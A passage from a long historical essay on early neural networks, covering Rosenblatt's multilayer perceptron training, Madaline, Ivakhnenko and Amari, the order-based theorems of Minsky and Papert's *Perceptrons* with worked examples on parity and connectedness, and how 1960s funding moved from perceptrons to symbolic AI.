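3. If an A-unit is silent and its weight would push towards the right answer, mark it "turn on" with probability p₂.
4. If an A-unit is silent and its weight is zero or would push the wrong way, mark it "turn on" with a small probability p₃.
5. Change the weights on the active inputs of each marked A-unit by a fixed amount, in the direction the mark requires.

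Step 4 gets the network started when no A-unit responds to a picture and keeps useful A-units from becoming permanently inactive, though it looks counterproductive.

Rosenblatt called this procedure "back-propagating error correction". It sends corrections backwards from the output, as the backpropagation of 1986 does. But it chooses units at random and passes back only the direction of each correction, whereas backpropagation calculates how much a small change in each weight would alter the error.

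Rosenblatt proved that the procedure reaches a solution with probability 1 if one exists, provided that every picture keeps recurring, the three probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, and the weights into the response units stay within fixed limits. Without those limits, one step of the proof was plausible but unproved. Even the proved result is weak, because it shows only that the A-units will eventually reach a workable arrangement and keep it long enough for the output weights to settle. Purely random changes would also reach a solution eventually, as they do with a single trainable layer.

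Carl Kesler simulated the procedure on a task of telling horizontal bars from vertical ones. Some of the networks had only 20 A-units for 40 pictures, so that fixed wiring would often leave no solution. With fixed wiring, networks with 50 inputs per A-unit did worse than those with four. With trainable inputs and probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, the 50-input networks did better than the four-input ones. Training the inputs made little difference when each A-unit had only four. If the A-units changed too readily, learning slowed down, because the output weights were adjusting to A-units that had already changed.

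A related program gave new random inputs to A-units that kept contributing to errors. It improved performance slightly but took too much computer time to allow many experiments. By the end of the book, Rosenblatt thought that a purely local rule probably could not train the inner connections efficiently, and he listed finding an efficient scheme as an open problem.

### Learning from the order of pictures

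Rosenblatt was more hopeful about another use of extra layers, which needed no error signal. Objects usually move gradually, so a picture of a square is likely to be followed by one of the same square in a slightly different position. A machine could therefore learn from the order of the pictures which ones belong together.

He designed such a machine with H. D. Block and Bruce Knight. Their four-layer perceptron has two layers of A-units between the retina and the response units. Each second-layer unit has a fixed connection from one first-layer unit that is strong enough to fire it, and adjustable connections from all the first-layer units. An adjustable connection gains weight whenever its first-layer unit fires at one moment and its second-layer unit fires at the next. All the adjustable weights also decay. If picture A often comes just before picture B, A's first-layer units come to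 excite B's second-layer units. The two pictures then activate some of the same second-layer units, so a response learned for one carries over to the other.

Rosenblatt calculated the result for four pictures. Pictures 1 and 3 share half their lit points, as do 2 and 4, and no other pair overlaps. The machine is shown 1 and 2 in alternation for a while, then 3 and 4, and then the cycle repeats. Grouping by overlap would therefore put 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, while grouping by timing would put 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. The table gives the share of second-layer units that respond to both pictures in a pair, for different ratios of the weights' growth rate to their decay rate.

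| Pair | Relation | Before | Moderate growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Often follow each other | 0 | 0.140 | 0.280 |
| 1 and 3 | Overlap | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 1 and 4 | Follow once per cycle | 0 | 0 | 0.280 |

With moderate growth, the grouping depends on timing rather than overlap, which an elementary perceptron could not have achieved. With fast growth, the single step from 4 back to 1 in each cycle is enough to link those two as well, and the grouping breaks down.

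The same mechanism should in principle give pure generalisation, even for shapes the machine has never seen. The machine is first shown many patterns, each followed by a copy shifted halfway across the retina. A new shape overlaps some of these patterns more than others, and inherits the links from those patterns to their shifted copies.

The simulated evidence came from a related design, the cross-coupled perceptron, in which the A-units of a single layer connect to one another. Trevor Barker wrote a program that simulated one with 102 A-units and a retina of 144 points. After showing the network a series of patterns and shifted copies, the program tested whether a response learned for a shape would carry over to a copy of that shape on fresh points of the retina. The average score of ten networks peaked below 0.60, where guessing would give 0.50, so they were still far from recognising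 a square wherever it appeared. But the effect was real, since all ten networks improved, and they had to overcome an initial bias against the right answer.

According to Rosenblatt (1963), in *Collected Technical Papers, Volume 2*, several readers of the four-layer analysis believed that the machine would not settle down if the pictures came in random order, because a long misleading run of pictures would eventually turn up and undo what it had learned. Harry Kesten proved a weaker result, that the network is very probably close to its predicted state at any given time if each picture changes the weights only slightly. To prove this, he had to replace the all-or-none units with units that respond gradually.

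None of this separated figure from ground. Rosenblatt thought connections from the response units back to the A-units might let a machine attend to one object at a time. But he counted this problem and the recognition of abstract relations among "the most baffling impediments" to further progress.

### Madaline and the job assigner

At Stanford, Widrow's group fed the same inputs to several Adalines and combined their outputs with a fixed rule such as a majority vote. They called this Madaline, for "many Adalines". Widrow's chapter on information storage in networks of Adaline "neurons" appeared in 1962, according to Stanford University's *Publications of Bernard Widrow*. Three Adalines and a majority vote are enough to compute XOR. One Adaline outputs + when only the first input is on, another outputs + when only the second is on, and the third always outputs +, so the majority is + when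 exactly one input is on.

Training needs a way to decide which Adaline to correct, and Madaline's "job assigner" gives the job to the one nearest to changing its answer. Suppose five Adalines receive a pattern whose correct label is +:

| Adaline | Sum | Vote | Sum after the update | New vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | + | 0.9 | + |
| 2 | −0.2 | − | 1.0 | + |
| 3 | −0.7 | − | −0.7 | − |
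| 4 | 0.4 | + | 0.4 | + |
| 5 | −1.3 | − | −1.3 | − |

The vote is 3 to 2 for −, so one Adaline has to switch to +. Of the three that voted −, Adaline 2 has the sum closest to zero. Suppose the pattern, including the constant input, is (1, 1, −1, 1) and Adaline 2 has weights (0.3, −0.4, 0.2, 0.1). Widrow and Hoff's rule changes these to (0.6, −0.1, −0.1, 0.4), which raises the sum from −0.2 to 1.0, and the vote is now 3 to 2 for +. Correcting Adaline 5 would also have worked, but each of its weights would have had to move by 0.575 instead of 0.3, with a greater risk of undoing what it had already learned. Widrow and Lehr call this preference for the smaller change the minimal disturbance principle.

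Madaline could therefore learn tasks that no single threshold unit could, but it still had only one trainable layer, because the vote never changed. The job assigner relied on this fixed vote. An extra + vote always helps a + answer, so there was no need to calculate how much each vote contributed. The convergence theorem for a single unit does not guarantee that Madaline's training will converge, because the job assigner can keep changing which Adaline is responsible for a pattern.

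Widrow and Lehr report that attempts at Stanford to train several layers failed, and that the group moved on to adaptive filters. They credit adaptive filters and the LMS rule with removing echoes from telephone lines, though some accounts credit Madaline. Robert Lucky and others at Bell Laboratories turned the filters and the rule into commercial products. Widrow returned to training several layers in 1987, when he, Winter and Baxter devised a rule for doing so with all-or-none units.

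### Ivakhnenko, Amari and the claims of priority

Researchers tried multilayer networks in the 1960s, although popular histories often say that nobody did so before the 1980s. Rosenblatt gave about 150 pages of his 1962 book to multilayer and cross-coupled perceptrons, and the 1963 Cornell volume includes simulations of a five-layer perceptron for analysing speech sounds. Two other lines of work in the same decade went further by giving up the all-or-none unit.

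In 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, in Soviet Ukraine, published what became known as the group method of data handling. In its usual form, each unit takes two inputs, u and v, and computes a + bu + cv + du² + ev² + fuv. Training builds the network one layer at a time:

1. Make a unit for every pair of inputs, and choose its six coefficients so that its output comes as close as possible to the desired final answer.
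2. Test the units on examples held back from the fitting, and keep the best.
3. Use the outputs of these units as the inputs to a new layer, and repeat.
4. Stop when another layer no longer improves the results on the held-back examples.

Ivakhnenko's method avoids the credit assignment problem because it fits every unit directly to the final answer. A single unit can even compute XOR, as u + v − 2uv. Many writers call the method the first deep learning, which is fair if a polynomial counts as a neuron. Ivakhnenko regarded it as a generalisation of the perceptron, but also as a form of regression. However, the method doesn't train the layers together, so an early layer cannot change to suit a later one. The often-cited eight-layer network dates from 1971. Kesler's simulations had trained more than one layer before Ivakhnenko's method did, though with modest results.

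Shun'ichi Amari, in Japan, has a better claim to having trained several layers together by the method that is now standard. In 1967 he published a scheme for training multilayer networks by stochastic gradient descent, which moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on the current example. This works only if the error changes smoothly with the weights. By Amari's account, his student Saito ran computer experiments in which a five-layer network with two trainable layers learned to separate classes that are not linearly separable. Amari's claim to the idea rests on the 1967 publication, and his claim to a working network rests on Saito's experiments. Neither makes him the inventor of backpropagation, an efficient way to calculate the direction for all the weights in one backward pass.

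## 1969: what Minsky and Papert proved

The convergence theorem guarantees that a perceptron will learn any task for which suitable weights exist, but it leaves open which tasks those are. Minsky and Papert (1967) remarked in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* that the large literature on perceptrons seemed to contain nothing on this question for geometrical properties of pictures. Their paper gave a first set of answers, and the book *Perceptrons* followed in 1969. Most of the proofs concern whether suitable weights exist, regardless of how they might be learned, so a better training method cannot overcome the limits they establish.

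### The machine in the book

A predicate is a yes-or-no question about a picture X, such as "is X convex?". Each A-unit computes a small predicate φ of its own, worth 1 or 0, and the machine answers yes if

α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + … + αₙφₙ(X) > θ

The weights α and the threshold θ can take any values. This is the elementary perceptron, with one trainable unit at the end, except that an A-unit can compute any function of the points connected to it. Minsky and Papert's A-units were therefore more powerful than Rosenblatt's, which were threshold units, and this makes a proof that their machine cannot do something stronger.

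The theory needs some limit on the A-units, because otherwise a single A-unit could compute the answer from the whole retina and the rest of the machine would merely pass it on. Minsky and Papert studied several limits. In a diameter-limited perceptron, each A-unit receives input only from points within one small region. In an order-limited perceptron, each A-unit receives input from at most k points, which may lie anywhere. They classed Rosenblatt's random perceptrons as order-limited machines with randomly chosen A-units. The Mark I fits that description, since each A-unit could receive input from at most 30 of the 400 points when all 512 A-units were in use.

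### Order

The order of a predicate is the smallest k for which a perceptron can compute it using A-units that each see at most k points. The definition puts no limit on the number of A-units or the size of the weights.

"At least M points are lit" has order 1, because one A-unit per point and equal weights will do. XOR has order 2. So does "exactly M points are lit", on a retina of any size, which is less obvious. Give every single point a weight of 2M − 1, and add an A-unit with weight −2 for every pair of points, firing when both are lit. With n points lit, the sum is

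(2M − 1)n − n(n − 1) = M² − (n − M)²

which reaches M² only when n = M. For M = 2 the weights are 3 and −2, and the sums for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 lit points are 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0.

A mask is an A-unit that fires exactly when all its points are lit. Minsky and Papert showed that masks can replace all other A-units without raising the order. For example, an A-unit for "the first point is lit and the second is dark" has the value x₁ − x₁x₂, which is one mask minus another. To find the order of a predicate, one can therefore consider only masks.

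### The group invariance theorem

In many tasks, the correct answer stays the same when the retina's points are rearranged in certain ways. Any rearrangement leaves a count of points unchanged, and shifts don't affect whether a shape appears somewhere on a wrap-around retina. The theorem applies when these rearrangements form a group, meaning that each can be undone and any two in succession amount to another in the group, and when they turn every A-unit in the machine into one that is also in the machine. Under those conditions, if the machine can do the task at all, it can do it with equal weights on A-units that can be turned into one another.

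The proof works by averaging. If a set of weights solves the problem, every rearranged version of a picture whose answer is yes must also get a yes. The sums for all these versions therefore exceed the threshold, and so does their average. The same reasoning applies to pictures whose answer is no. In both cases, the average equals the sum that the original picture would produce in a machine whose weights have been averaged within each class of A-units, so the averaged weights also solve the problem. For OR, if the weights 1 and 3 work, so do 3 and 1, and so do their averages, 2 and 2.

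On a wrap-around retina, a predicate of order 1 that ignores shifts can therefore be computed with equal weights on all points, so it can only compare the number of lit points with a threshold. This limit applies to every pair of shapes, including the X and the circle that an Adaline could not separate.

### Parity

The parity predicate is true when the number of lit points is odd. Rearranging the points doesn't change its value, so all masks of the same size can share a weight. If n points are lit, the number of active masks of size j is the number of ways to choose j points out of n, which is a polynomial in n of degree j. If no mask has more than K points, the weighted sum over all masks is a polynomial in n of degree at most K.

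That polynomial must be at or below the threshold for n = 0, above it for n = 1, at or below it for n = 2, and so on up to the full retina. It changes sides once for every point on the retina, and a polynomial of degree K can do so at most K times. So K must equal the number of points, and at least one A-unit must be connected to every point.

Take three points, and suppose no A-unit sees more than two. Let a be the weight of each single point and b that of each pair. The sums for 0, 1, 2 and 3 lit points are

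S₀ = 0, S₁ = a, S₂ = 2a + b, S₃ = 3a + 3b

and whatever a and b are, S₃ + 3S₁ = S₀ + 3S₂. Parity requires S₁ and S₃ to be above θ, which puts the left side above 4θ. It requires S₀ and S₂ to be at or below θ, which puts the right side at or below 4θ. The two sides cannot be equal, so there is no solution.

A mask on all three points removes the difficulty, and a fourth point calls for a mask on all four. The weights 1, −2, 4 and −8 then work:

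| Points lit | Single points (1 each) | Pairs (−2 each) | Triples (4 each) | All four (−8) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | −12 | 16 | −8 | 0 |

Without the last mask, the sum for four lit points would be 8 and the machine would call four an odd number.

### Weights that double with every point

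The doubling in that example is unavoidable. Minsky and Papert proved that a machine computing parity with masks needs every possible mask and weights that grow at least as fast as powers of two. A retina of only 20 points has 1,048,575 masks, with weights from 1 to 524,288. If the Mark I had used its maximum of 11 volts for the largest weight, the smallest would have been about 21 microvolts, far below the 5 millivolts its response units could detect. By Minsky and Papert's count, storing the weights takes twice as much memory as a list of all the pictures with an even number of lit points.

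Training is also slow. The largest mask fires only for the fully lit picture, so its weight changes only when the machine gets that picture wrong. With corrections of size 1 and weights starting from zero, a 20-point retina needs at least 524,288 corrections for this one picture. If each of the 1,048,576 pictures appears once per pass, that means about 550 billion showings. The convergence theorem still holds, but Minsky and Papert called citing it as reassurance vacuous, since trying every setting would also succeed eventually. They reported geometrical tasks for which learning time grows even faster than exponentially with the size of the retina.

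These figures depend on the choice of masks. A machine with other A-units can compute parity with weights of 1 and −1, as the two-layer machine below does. Minsky and Papert believed that their examples of enormous weights were typical, but that was an opinion about tasks they had not analysed.

### One piece or two

Telling whether a figure is in one piece is a more serious test of a perceptron than counting lit points, because a machine that cannot do it will have trouble picking objects out of a scene. A figure is connected if one can get from any lit square to any other by stepping between lit squares that share an edge.

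Here are two figures on a retina of seven rows. The odd rows are always fully lit, so a figure of this type is connected exactly when each of the three even rows has at least one lit square.

```
connected       two pieces
# # # #         # # # #
# # # #         # # # .
# # # #         # # # #
# . . .         # # # .
# # # #         # # # #
# . . .         . . . .
# # # #         # # # #
```

Suppose no A-unit sees more than two points. Within this family, rearranging the squares in a gap row, or swapping two gap rows, does not affect whether a figure is connected. By the group invariance theorem, the machine can therefore do no more than count three things in the gap rows:

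| | Connected figure | Two pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Lit squares | 6 | 6 |
| Lit pairs in the same row | 6 | 6 |
| Lit pairs in different rows | 9 | 9 |

The counts agree, so the sums agree, and the machine gives both figures the same answer. Connectedness has an order above 2.

The general proof uses the same comb-like figures with m gap rows of 4m² squares each. The sum is now a polynomial in the numbers of lit squares in the gap rows, x₁ to xₘ, with degree at most K. To get back to one variable, Minsky and Papert set xᵢ = (t − (2i − 1))² and let t run from 0 to 2m. With three gap rows, this gives:

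| t | Lit squares in the three gap rows | Connected? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 9, 25 | yes |
| 1 | 0, 4, 16 | no |
| 2 | 1, 1, 9 | yes |
| 3 | 4, 0, 4 | no |
| 4 | 9, 1, 1 | yes |
| 5 | 16, 4, 0 | no |
| 6 | 25, 9, 1 | yes |

At every odd t exactly one row is empty. The answer changes 2m times, so the polynomial in t must have degree at least 2m. Its degree is at most 2K because of the squaring, so K is at least m, and m can be as large as the retina allows.

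This argument shows that the order must grow at least as fast as the cube root of the number of points. In a note added while the paper was in proof, Minsky and Papert improved this bound to the square root. If the edges of the retina join up, a different construction gives a lower bound of about a twelfth of the number of points. On a retina of 100 by 100 points, some A-units would then have to take input from more than 800 points each, which is hardly local.

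Diameter-limited machines fail at even simpler tasks, such as telling one lit point from two. If lighting one point on a blank retina pushes the sum over the threshold, lighting a second point far away pushes it higher still, because no A-unit is connected to both. They fail on connectedness for the same reason. A long disconnected figure can be drawn so that a change at either end connects it, but making both changes leaves it disconnected. Each change raises the sum, so both together raise it further, and the machine wrongly outputs "connected".

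A serial program, by contrast, can easily tell whether a figure is connected. Minsky and Papert described one that scans the retina square by square. When it meets an edge of the figure, it follows the edge around to check whether it has been there before. It stores only two positions, which takes about 27 bits for a 100-by-100 retina. People seem to need a similar step-by-step process. The cover of *Perceptrons* shows two spiral figures, one connected and one not, and most readers have to follow the lines to tell which is which.

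### What a low order is enough for

Most retellings leave out what Minsky and Papert proved perceptrons can do. Convexity, for example, has order at most 3, even though it seems as global as connectedness. A perceptron can test for it using one A-unit for every two squares that have a third exactly halfway between them. The unit fires if the two are lit and the middle one is dark. If no unit fires, the figure is convex, apart from a few uninteresting exceptions caused by the grid. On a 20 by 20 retina this takes 19,800 A-units, all with the same weight. The method works because three squares can be enough to prove that a figure isn't convex, whereas no small group of squares can prove that a figure isn't connected.

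Minsky and Papert found several more:

| Predicate | Order |
|---|---|
| The area lies between two limits | 2 |
| The figure is symmetrical about a given line | 2 |
| The figure is an upright rectangle, solid or hollow | at most 3 |
| The figure is a hollow square | 3 |
| The figure is the outline of a circle | at most 4 |

The hollow square surprised them, since comparing the lengths of two sides seems to need four points.

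Perceptrons can still compute some topological properties, which are those that survive stretching. The number of lit squares, minus the number of adjacent lit pairs, plus the number of fully lit two-by-two blocks, equals the number of pieces minus the number of holes, and no A-unit has to see more than four points. The book shows that functions of this number are the only topological predicates whose order stays fixed as the retina grows. If a task contains no figures with holes, the number counts the pieces, and a perceptron of order 4 can recognise connected figures perfectly. The theorem on connectedness therefore depends on the machine having to deal with every possible figure.

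Minsky and Papert warned against making too much of the positive results. The number of A-units grows roughly as the k-th power of the number of points, the thresholds are so sharp that noise can upset them, and a slight change in the definition of a pattern can ruin the method. Combining easy predicates can also produce a hard one. Suppose a retina is divided into regions A, B and C. "A has more lit points than C" and "B has more lit points than C" each have order 1, but the order of "both are true" grows without limit. *The AND/OR theorem for perceptrons*, a journal paper on this result, starts from the same group invariance theorem.

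### A second layer, and the word "sterile"

The obvious solution to the problem in the last example is to compute the two easy predicates separately and combine them with an AND. Minsky and Papert discussed machines of this type in 1967 and named them after Augusto Gamba, an Italian physicist who had built some. In a Gamba machine, each A-unit is a threshold unit that can take input from the entire retina.

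Such a machine can compute parity easily. One A-unit fires if at least one point is lit, the next if at least two are lit, and so on, and their weights alternate between 1 and −1. With three points lit, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with four it is 0. A retina of 400 points needs 400 A-units, where the machine built from masks needed 2⁴⁰⁰ − 1. This does not contradict the parity theorem, because every A-unit is connected to every point. Minsky and Papert had already published this network, so their book did not show that neural networks cannot compute parity.

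They were "quite certain" that the success would not carry over to deeper geometrical properties, though they admitted that their methods did not apply to these machines, which they did not understand very well. They conjectured, without offering a proof, that the number of A-units needed for connectedness would approach the number of closed curves one can draw on the retina, which is astronomical.

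In the final chapter, Minsky and Papert ask whether their results extend to machines with many layers. They see no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues, such as its learning theorem, carry over. In the book's best-known sentence, they call it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". They put this judgment more firmly in a 1971 report to the bodies that funded their work, writing that virtually nothing was known about what Gamba machines could compute, but that they believed these machines could do little more than a low-order perceptron. Their own solution for parity was already a counterexample to this belief.

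### From the theorems to a verdict

The conclusion Minsky and Papert drew about learning machines in their introduction is narrower than its reputation suggests. They wrote that adjusting weights can be practical when the A-units suit the task, as in Arthur Samuel's checkers program. They saw little hope in giving a high-order problem to a perceptron whose A-units were chosen without a particular task in mind. The theorems support this conclusion well, as do the Mark I's troubles with letters and clutter.

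The theorems give much weaker support to the claim that "perceptrons don't work." They count a machine as a failure unless it gives the right answer for every possible picture, so even one error in a thousand pictures is too many. They also concern particular predicates, and nobody had shown that telling an E from an F, or a ship from a storage tank, has a high order. Minsky and Papert themselves expected Gamba machines to do well on printed characters.

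Rosenblatt's defenders could also point out that he never required A-units to be local. If some A-units see the whole retina, the bounds on order no longer apply, and he had proved that an elementary perceptron with enough A-units can perform any classification. But if the A-units fire at random, Cover's count of two patterns per weight means that correctly classifying every picture a 400-point retina can receive would take about 2³⁹⁹ of them. Minsky and Papert made the same objection without the number, and I find no good answer to it for random wiring. The objection fails for A-units that are designed or shaped by learning, as parity shows.

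### The story about XOR

A single threshold unit cannot compute XOR, and many summaries reduce the book to this small fact. Lehigh University's *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry*, a page in a library exhibit, names XOR as the logic problem that exposed the perceptron's limits. But the machine in the book has A-units in front of the threshold unit, and three of them are enough to compute XOR. In 1967 Minsky and Papert used the opposite of XOR to introduce the group invariance theorem and called the example "almost trivial".

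The confusion is understandable because parity on two points is XOR, but the theorem is about what happens as the number of points grows. In an online comment decades later, Minsky complained that people who repeat the XOR story have not read the book. He restated the result as a need for many units that each see every point, although the theorem requires only one such unit.

### Reviews and replies

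Allen Newell, one of the founders of symbolic AI, opened his review in *Science* by calling *Perceptrons* a great book. Rosenblatt's collaborator H. D. Block was more critical. *Minsky & Papert's "Perceptrons"* (2017) quotes his 1970 review, which praises Minsky and Papert's "mathematical virtuosity" but calls the title "seriously misleading". Block objected that they had taken the name of a large family of machines, applied it to a restricted subset, and then shown that the subset was limited. He was right about the name, since Rosenblatt had also used "perceptron" for multilayer and cross-coupled networks, which the theorems do not cover. But the objection does not affect the mathematics, and the elementary perceptron was the kind that Rosenblatt's group had studied most.

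Minsky and Papert's lasting answer to their critics was about scale. They warn in their introduction that no good can come of experiments that ignore limits which appear "as soon as the small model is scaled up to a usable size". In the expanded edition of 1988, they argued that the newer multilayer networks still had this problem. Minsky later added that backpropagation refutes none of the theorems. He was right, because the theorems are about whether suitable weights exist, and backpropagation is a way to search for them.

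He also claimed that extra layers help only if the number of units grows exponentially, and that a network without loops would need about as many layers as the retina has points to recognise connectedness. He conceded that he had no decent proof of the second claim, and it is false. A network can start with a unit for each pair of squares that fires if both are lit and they are the same or adjacent. In the next stage, the unit for each pair fires if some third square links to both, which finds paths of up to two steps. Each further stage doubles the length, so 14 stages cover every possible path on a retina of 100 by 100. With two layers per stage and a few more to check that every lit pair is linked, about 30 layers are enough, against Minsky's 10,000. Each stage needs roughly a trillion units, far too many to build in 1969, but that number grows only as the cube of the number of points.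 A person worked out this wiring, so the construction doesn't show that training would find it.

In his foreword to a reissue of *Perceptrons*, Bottou (2017) sets aside whether the book killed research on perceptrons, which he considers the wrong question, and asks what Minsky and Papert understood that was missing from research in the 1960s and 1980s, and probably from deep learning as well. Part of the answer is their definition of order, which let them work out how the demands of a task grow with the size of the retina before anyone built the machine. Rosenblatt could use his equations to predict how well a given perceptron would learn squares and circles, but he had no comparable way to tell that connectedness would be so much harder than convexity.

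## 1963 to 1985: why money and researchers moved away

The dates alone make it hard to believe the common account that *Perceptrons* killed research on neural networks. In a typical version from 1988, which Olazaran quotes, Rosenblatt oversold his machine, Minsky and Papert exposed some of its limits, and research money moved almost entirely to symbolic AI until the early 1980s. *Kernelled Connections* (2020), an essay on the perceptron's social history, repeats the common view that the book led to an "AI winter" of about fifteen years, but describes the book's role as more complicated.

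| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 1950s to early 1960s | Minsky and Rosenblatt argue at conferences |
| 1961 | Minsky criticises perceptrons in print |
| 1963 | Papert joins Minsky at MIT; the Navy's money for the Cornell laboratory's perceptron project runs out |
| 1965 to 1966 | The groups at Stanford University and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) turn to other work |
| 1967 | Minsky and Papert publish their first theorems |
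| 1969 | *Perceptrons* appears |
| 1971 | Rosenblatt dies |

Minsky and Rosenblatt had known each other since they were classmates at the Bronx High School of Science. People in computing remembered their quarrels on conference platforms as "great spectator sport". Charles Rosen, who led the SRI group, thought Minsky resented a newcomer winning fame in a field Minsky had tried and left. Rosen opposed Minsky in the quarrel, so his opinion is weak evidence about Minsky's feelings.

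Minsky and Rosenblatt agreed on the facts more than their quarrels suggest. In 1961 Minsky wrote that randomly wired perceptrons could probably never recognise "the class of figures having two separated parts", and that they could not recognise a shape in a new place unless they had already seen it in nearly every position. Rosenblatt included both weaknesses in his own list of unsolved problems. In the same journal volume as Minsky's article, J. K. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate what a single layer can't do. Hawkins added that several layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody knew how to train the intermediate ones. Engineers could therefore read about the single-layer limitation eight years before the publication of *Perceptrons*, the book that supposedly revealed it.

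The book took so long because Minsky and Papert wanted proofs. After about three years of work they laid it out, found unresolved problems and kept working. Meanwhile, their objections circulated, and the researchers Olazaran interviewed confirmed that these had affected the field by the mid-1960s. The arguments could therefore have done damage before the book was published in 1969.

### Stanford turns to antennas

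Widrow told Olazaran that his group had "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training networks with several layers. Meanwhile, the group's learning rule was working very well on another problem.

An adaptive antenna multiplies the signal from each of its receiving elements by a weight and adds the results. With two elements and weights of 1 and −1, a signal that reaches both at the same moment cancels out, while one from another direction reaches them at different times and partly survives. The learning rule adjusts the weights until the antenna is least sensitive in the direction of a jammer. Mathematically, this is a single Adaline without its threshold. It needs only one layer, and Widrow could prove that it worked. Adaptive filters in modems used the same rule to correct the distortions of each telephone line, and Widrow said they let a line carry four times as much data.

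He dated the change of direction to about 1965 or 1966, when he said his student Marcian Hoff left to join Intel. Intel did not exist until 1968, so he misremembered at least part of this. But the group published its work on adaptive antennas in 1967, which still puts the move before the book.

### SRI builds a robot

SRI's money for Minos ran out at about the same time, and each improvement took more effort than the last. Nils Nilsson, who had written a book on learning machines in 1965, also tried to train more than one layer and made little progress. His colleagues Richard Duda and Peter Hart were impressed by a program that Larry Roberts had written at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The program turned photographs of blocks into line drawings and compared them with stored descriptions of the blocks' shapes.

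Rosen gathered 15 to 25 people once or twice a week for three or four months to choose a new project. They settled on a mobile robot, later called Shakey, which could find its way around a room with large obstacles and carry out simple tasks such as moving a block. They hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to program it, and he taught them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI.

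They wanted funding from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Persuading the agency took a year and a half to two years, partly because some of the people they had to convince disliked perceptrons. Rosen recalled that their eventual supporter in the department hoped for a mechanical spy.

Minsky cited SRI's conversion as a good example of the crisis in neural networks. He also had some part in it. He had consulted for the group a couple of times, and Rosen complained that he "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Still, Rosen and Nilsson could see without a theorem that the work had slowed down. Both gave stalled progress as a reason for stopping, and Rosen also cited a lack of money.

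### What the Navy and ARPA paid

The surviving funding figures are patchy, and several come from memory.

| Money | Amount | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Navy, for the perceptron in 1958 | $40,000 | Dobson and Mosteirin |
| Navy, planned for 1959 | $100,000 | Dobson and Mosteirin |
| Navy research office, typical level in the 1960s | $40,000 to $50,000 | Marvin Denicoff, who worked there |
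| ARPA, what it could give a project in the 1960s | Hundreds of thousands, or even millions | Denicoff |
| ARPA, to MIT in 1963 | $2.2 million | Techopedia |
| Rosenblatt's grants a few years before 1971 | Hundreds of thousands a year | Richard O'Brien of Cornell |

The MIT grant, which Techopedia describes as money for machine-aided cognition, was more than forty times the Navy's typical figure. This comparison overstates the AI group's advantage because the grant also paid for much besides AI, but the difference in scale is real. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2023), the historian Thomas Haigh describes how ARPA supported well-connected groups without formal competitive review or a promise of specific results. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of ARPA's computing office, had taught at MIT, sent it a great deal of government money, and later returned to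 run the project that included Minsky's group.

Rosenblatt had no such connections. He had taken part in some kind of peace movement during the Korean War and never received a security clearance. Marshall Yovits, his funder at the Navy, said they managed to work together anyway. Denicoff thought the main difficulty was that Rosenblatt offered traditional science and no large practical benefit. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money "well before" the book came out.

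O'Brien, who headed the biology division where Rosenblatt worked at the end of his life, gave a different explanation. At a memorial in 1971, he said that Rosenblatt had been a victim of the Mansfield Amendment, a clause in the defence budget for 1970 that limited military funds to research with direct military relevance, and that his grants had then "melted like summer snow". O'Brien and Denicoff may both be right. Rosenblatt was also running experiments on whether rats could pass on memories, and the Navy kept funding smaller projects of that kind after it lost interest in large perceptrons.

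Rosenblatt himself never gave up on the perceptron. In his last years he worked on one called Tobermory, after the talking cat in a short story by Saki. He wanted it to see and hear a mouse run across the room and identify it aloud as a mouse. The equipment filled a large room. He drowned on his 43rd birthday, in July 1971, while sailing on Chesapeake Bay with two students.

### "Some hostility"

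Minsky and Papert were open about research funding being among their reasons for writing the book. Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 people were seeking funds for bigger machines that "didn't seem to be going anywhere", and that this was when he and Papert tried to work out the theory. Olazaran dates their decision to about 1963. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert admits to "some hostility in the energy behind the research" and says that misleading practical projects were wasting funds and effort. In the book, they confessed to a "therapeutic compulsion" to dispel a mystique about machines whose memories are spread throughout a network. People often hold against them the phrase that they "set out to kill the perceptron". It comes from Jeremy Bernstein's 1981 profile of Minsky, in which Bernstein immediately softened it to say that they set out to establish the machine's limitations.

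Papert maintained that he and Minsky were motivated mainly by things other than hostility to neural networks when they wrote *Perceptrons*. He said they had moved from asking whether networks were good to asking what they were good for, and he pointed out that more than half the book concerns things perceptrons can do. The book's contents support him. His motives also don't affect whether the proofs are valid.

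Papert explained what happened next with a fairy tale. Two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, competed for the favour of Lord DARPA (the name ARPA took in the 1970s), and the artificial one sent two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, to kill her sister, Snow White. The heart they brought back as proof was a pig's, meaning that their book had shown much less than its readers thought. Papert blamed the culture of AI, in which researchers wanted one mechanism for all intelligence and sponsors rewarded claims that went beyond what had been achieved. In that climate, people took a proof about one class of networks as a judgement on all of them.

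Much of this is true, but it understates Minsky and Papert's responsibility. They had themselves called the extension to many layers "sterile", though only as an intuitive judgment.

Minsky gave two incompatible accounts of the book's effect. In Bernstein's profile, he said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those". He thought the book had been too good, because it solved all the easy problems and left nothing for students to do. But about eight years later he told Olazaran that perceptrons were already "really dead" when SRI took up robots, an account that fits the dates better.

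His counts are just as loose. *Perceptrons* mentions perhaps as many as a hundred groups, and then "hundreds of projects and experiments". In the interview he put the number of projects at "maybe thousands". These counts may not contradict one another, since groups, projects and papers are different things, but none of them came with a list. The hundred groups is the most believable figure because it is the lowest and dates from the time. Most of those groups do not appear in the histories, which follow three or four laboratories.

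### How the argument closed

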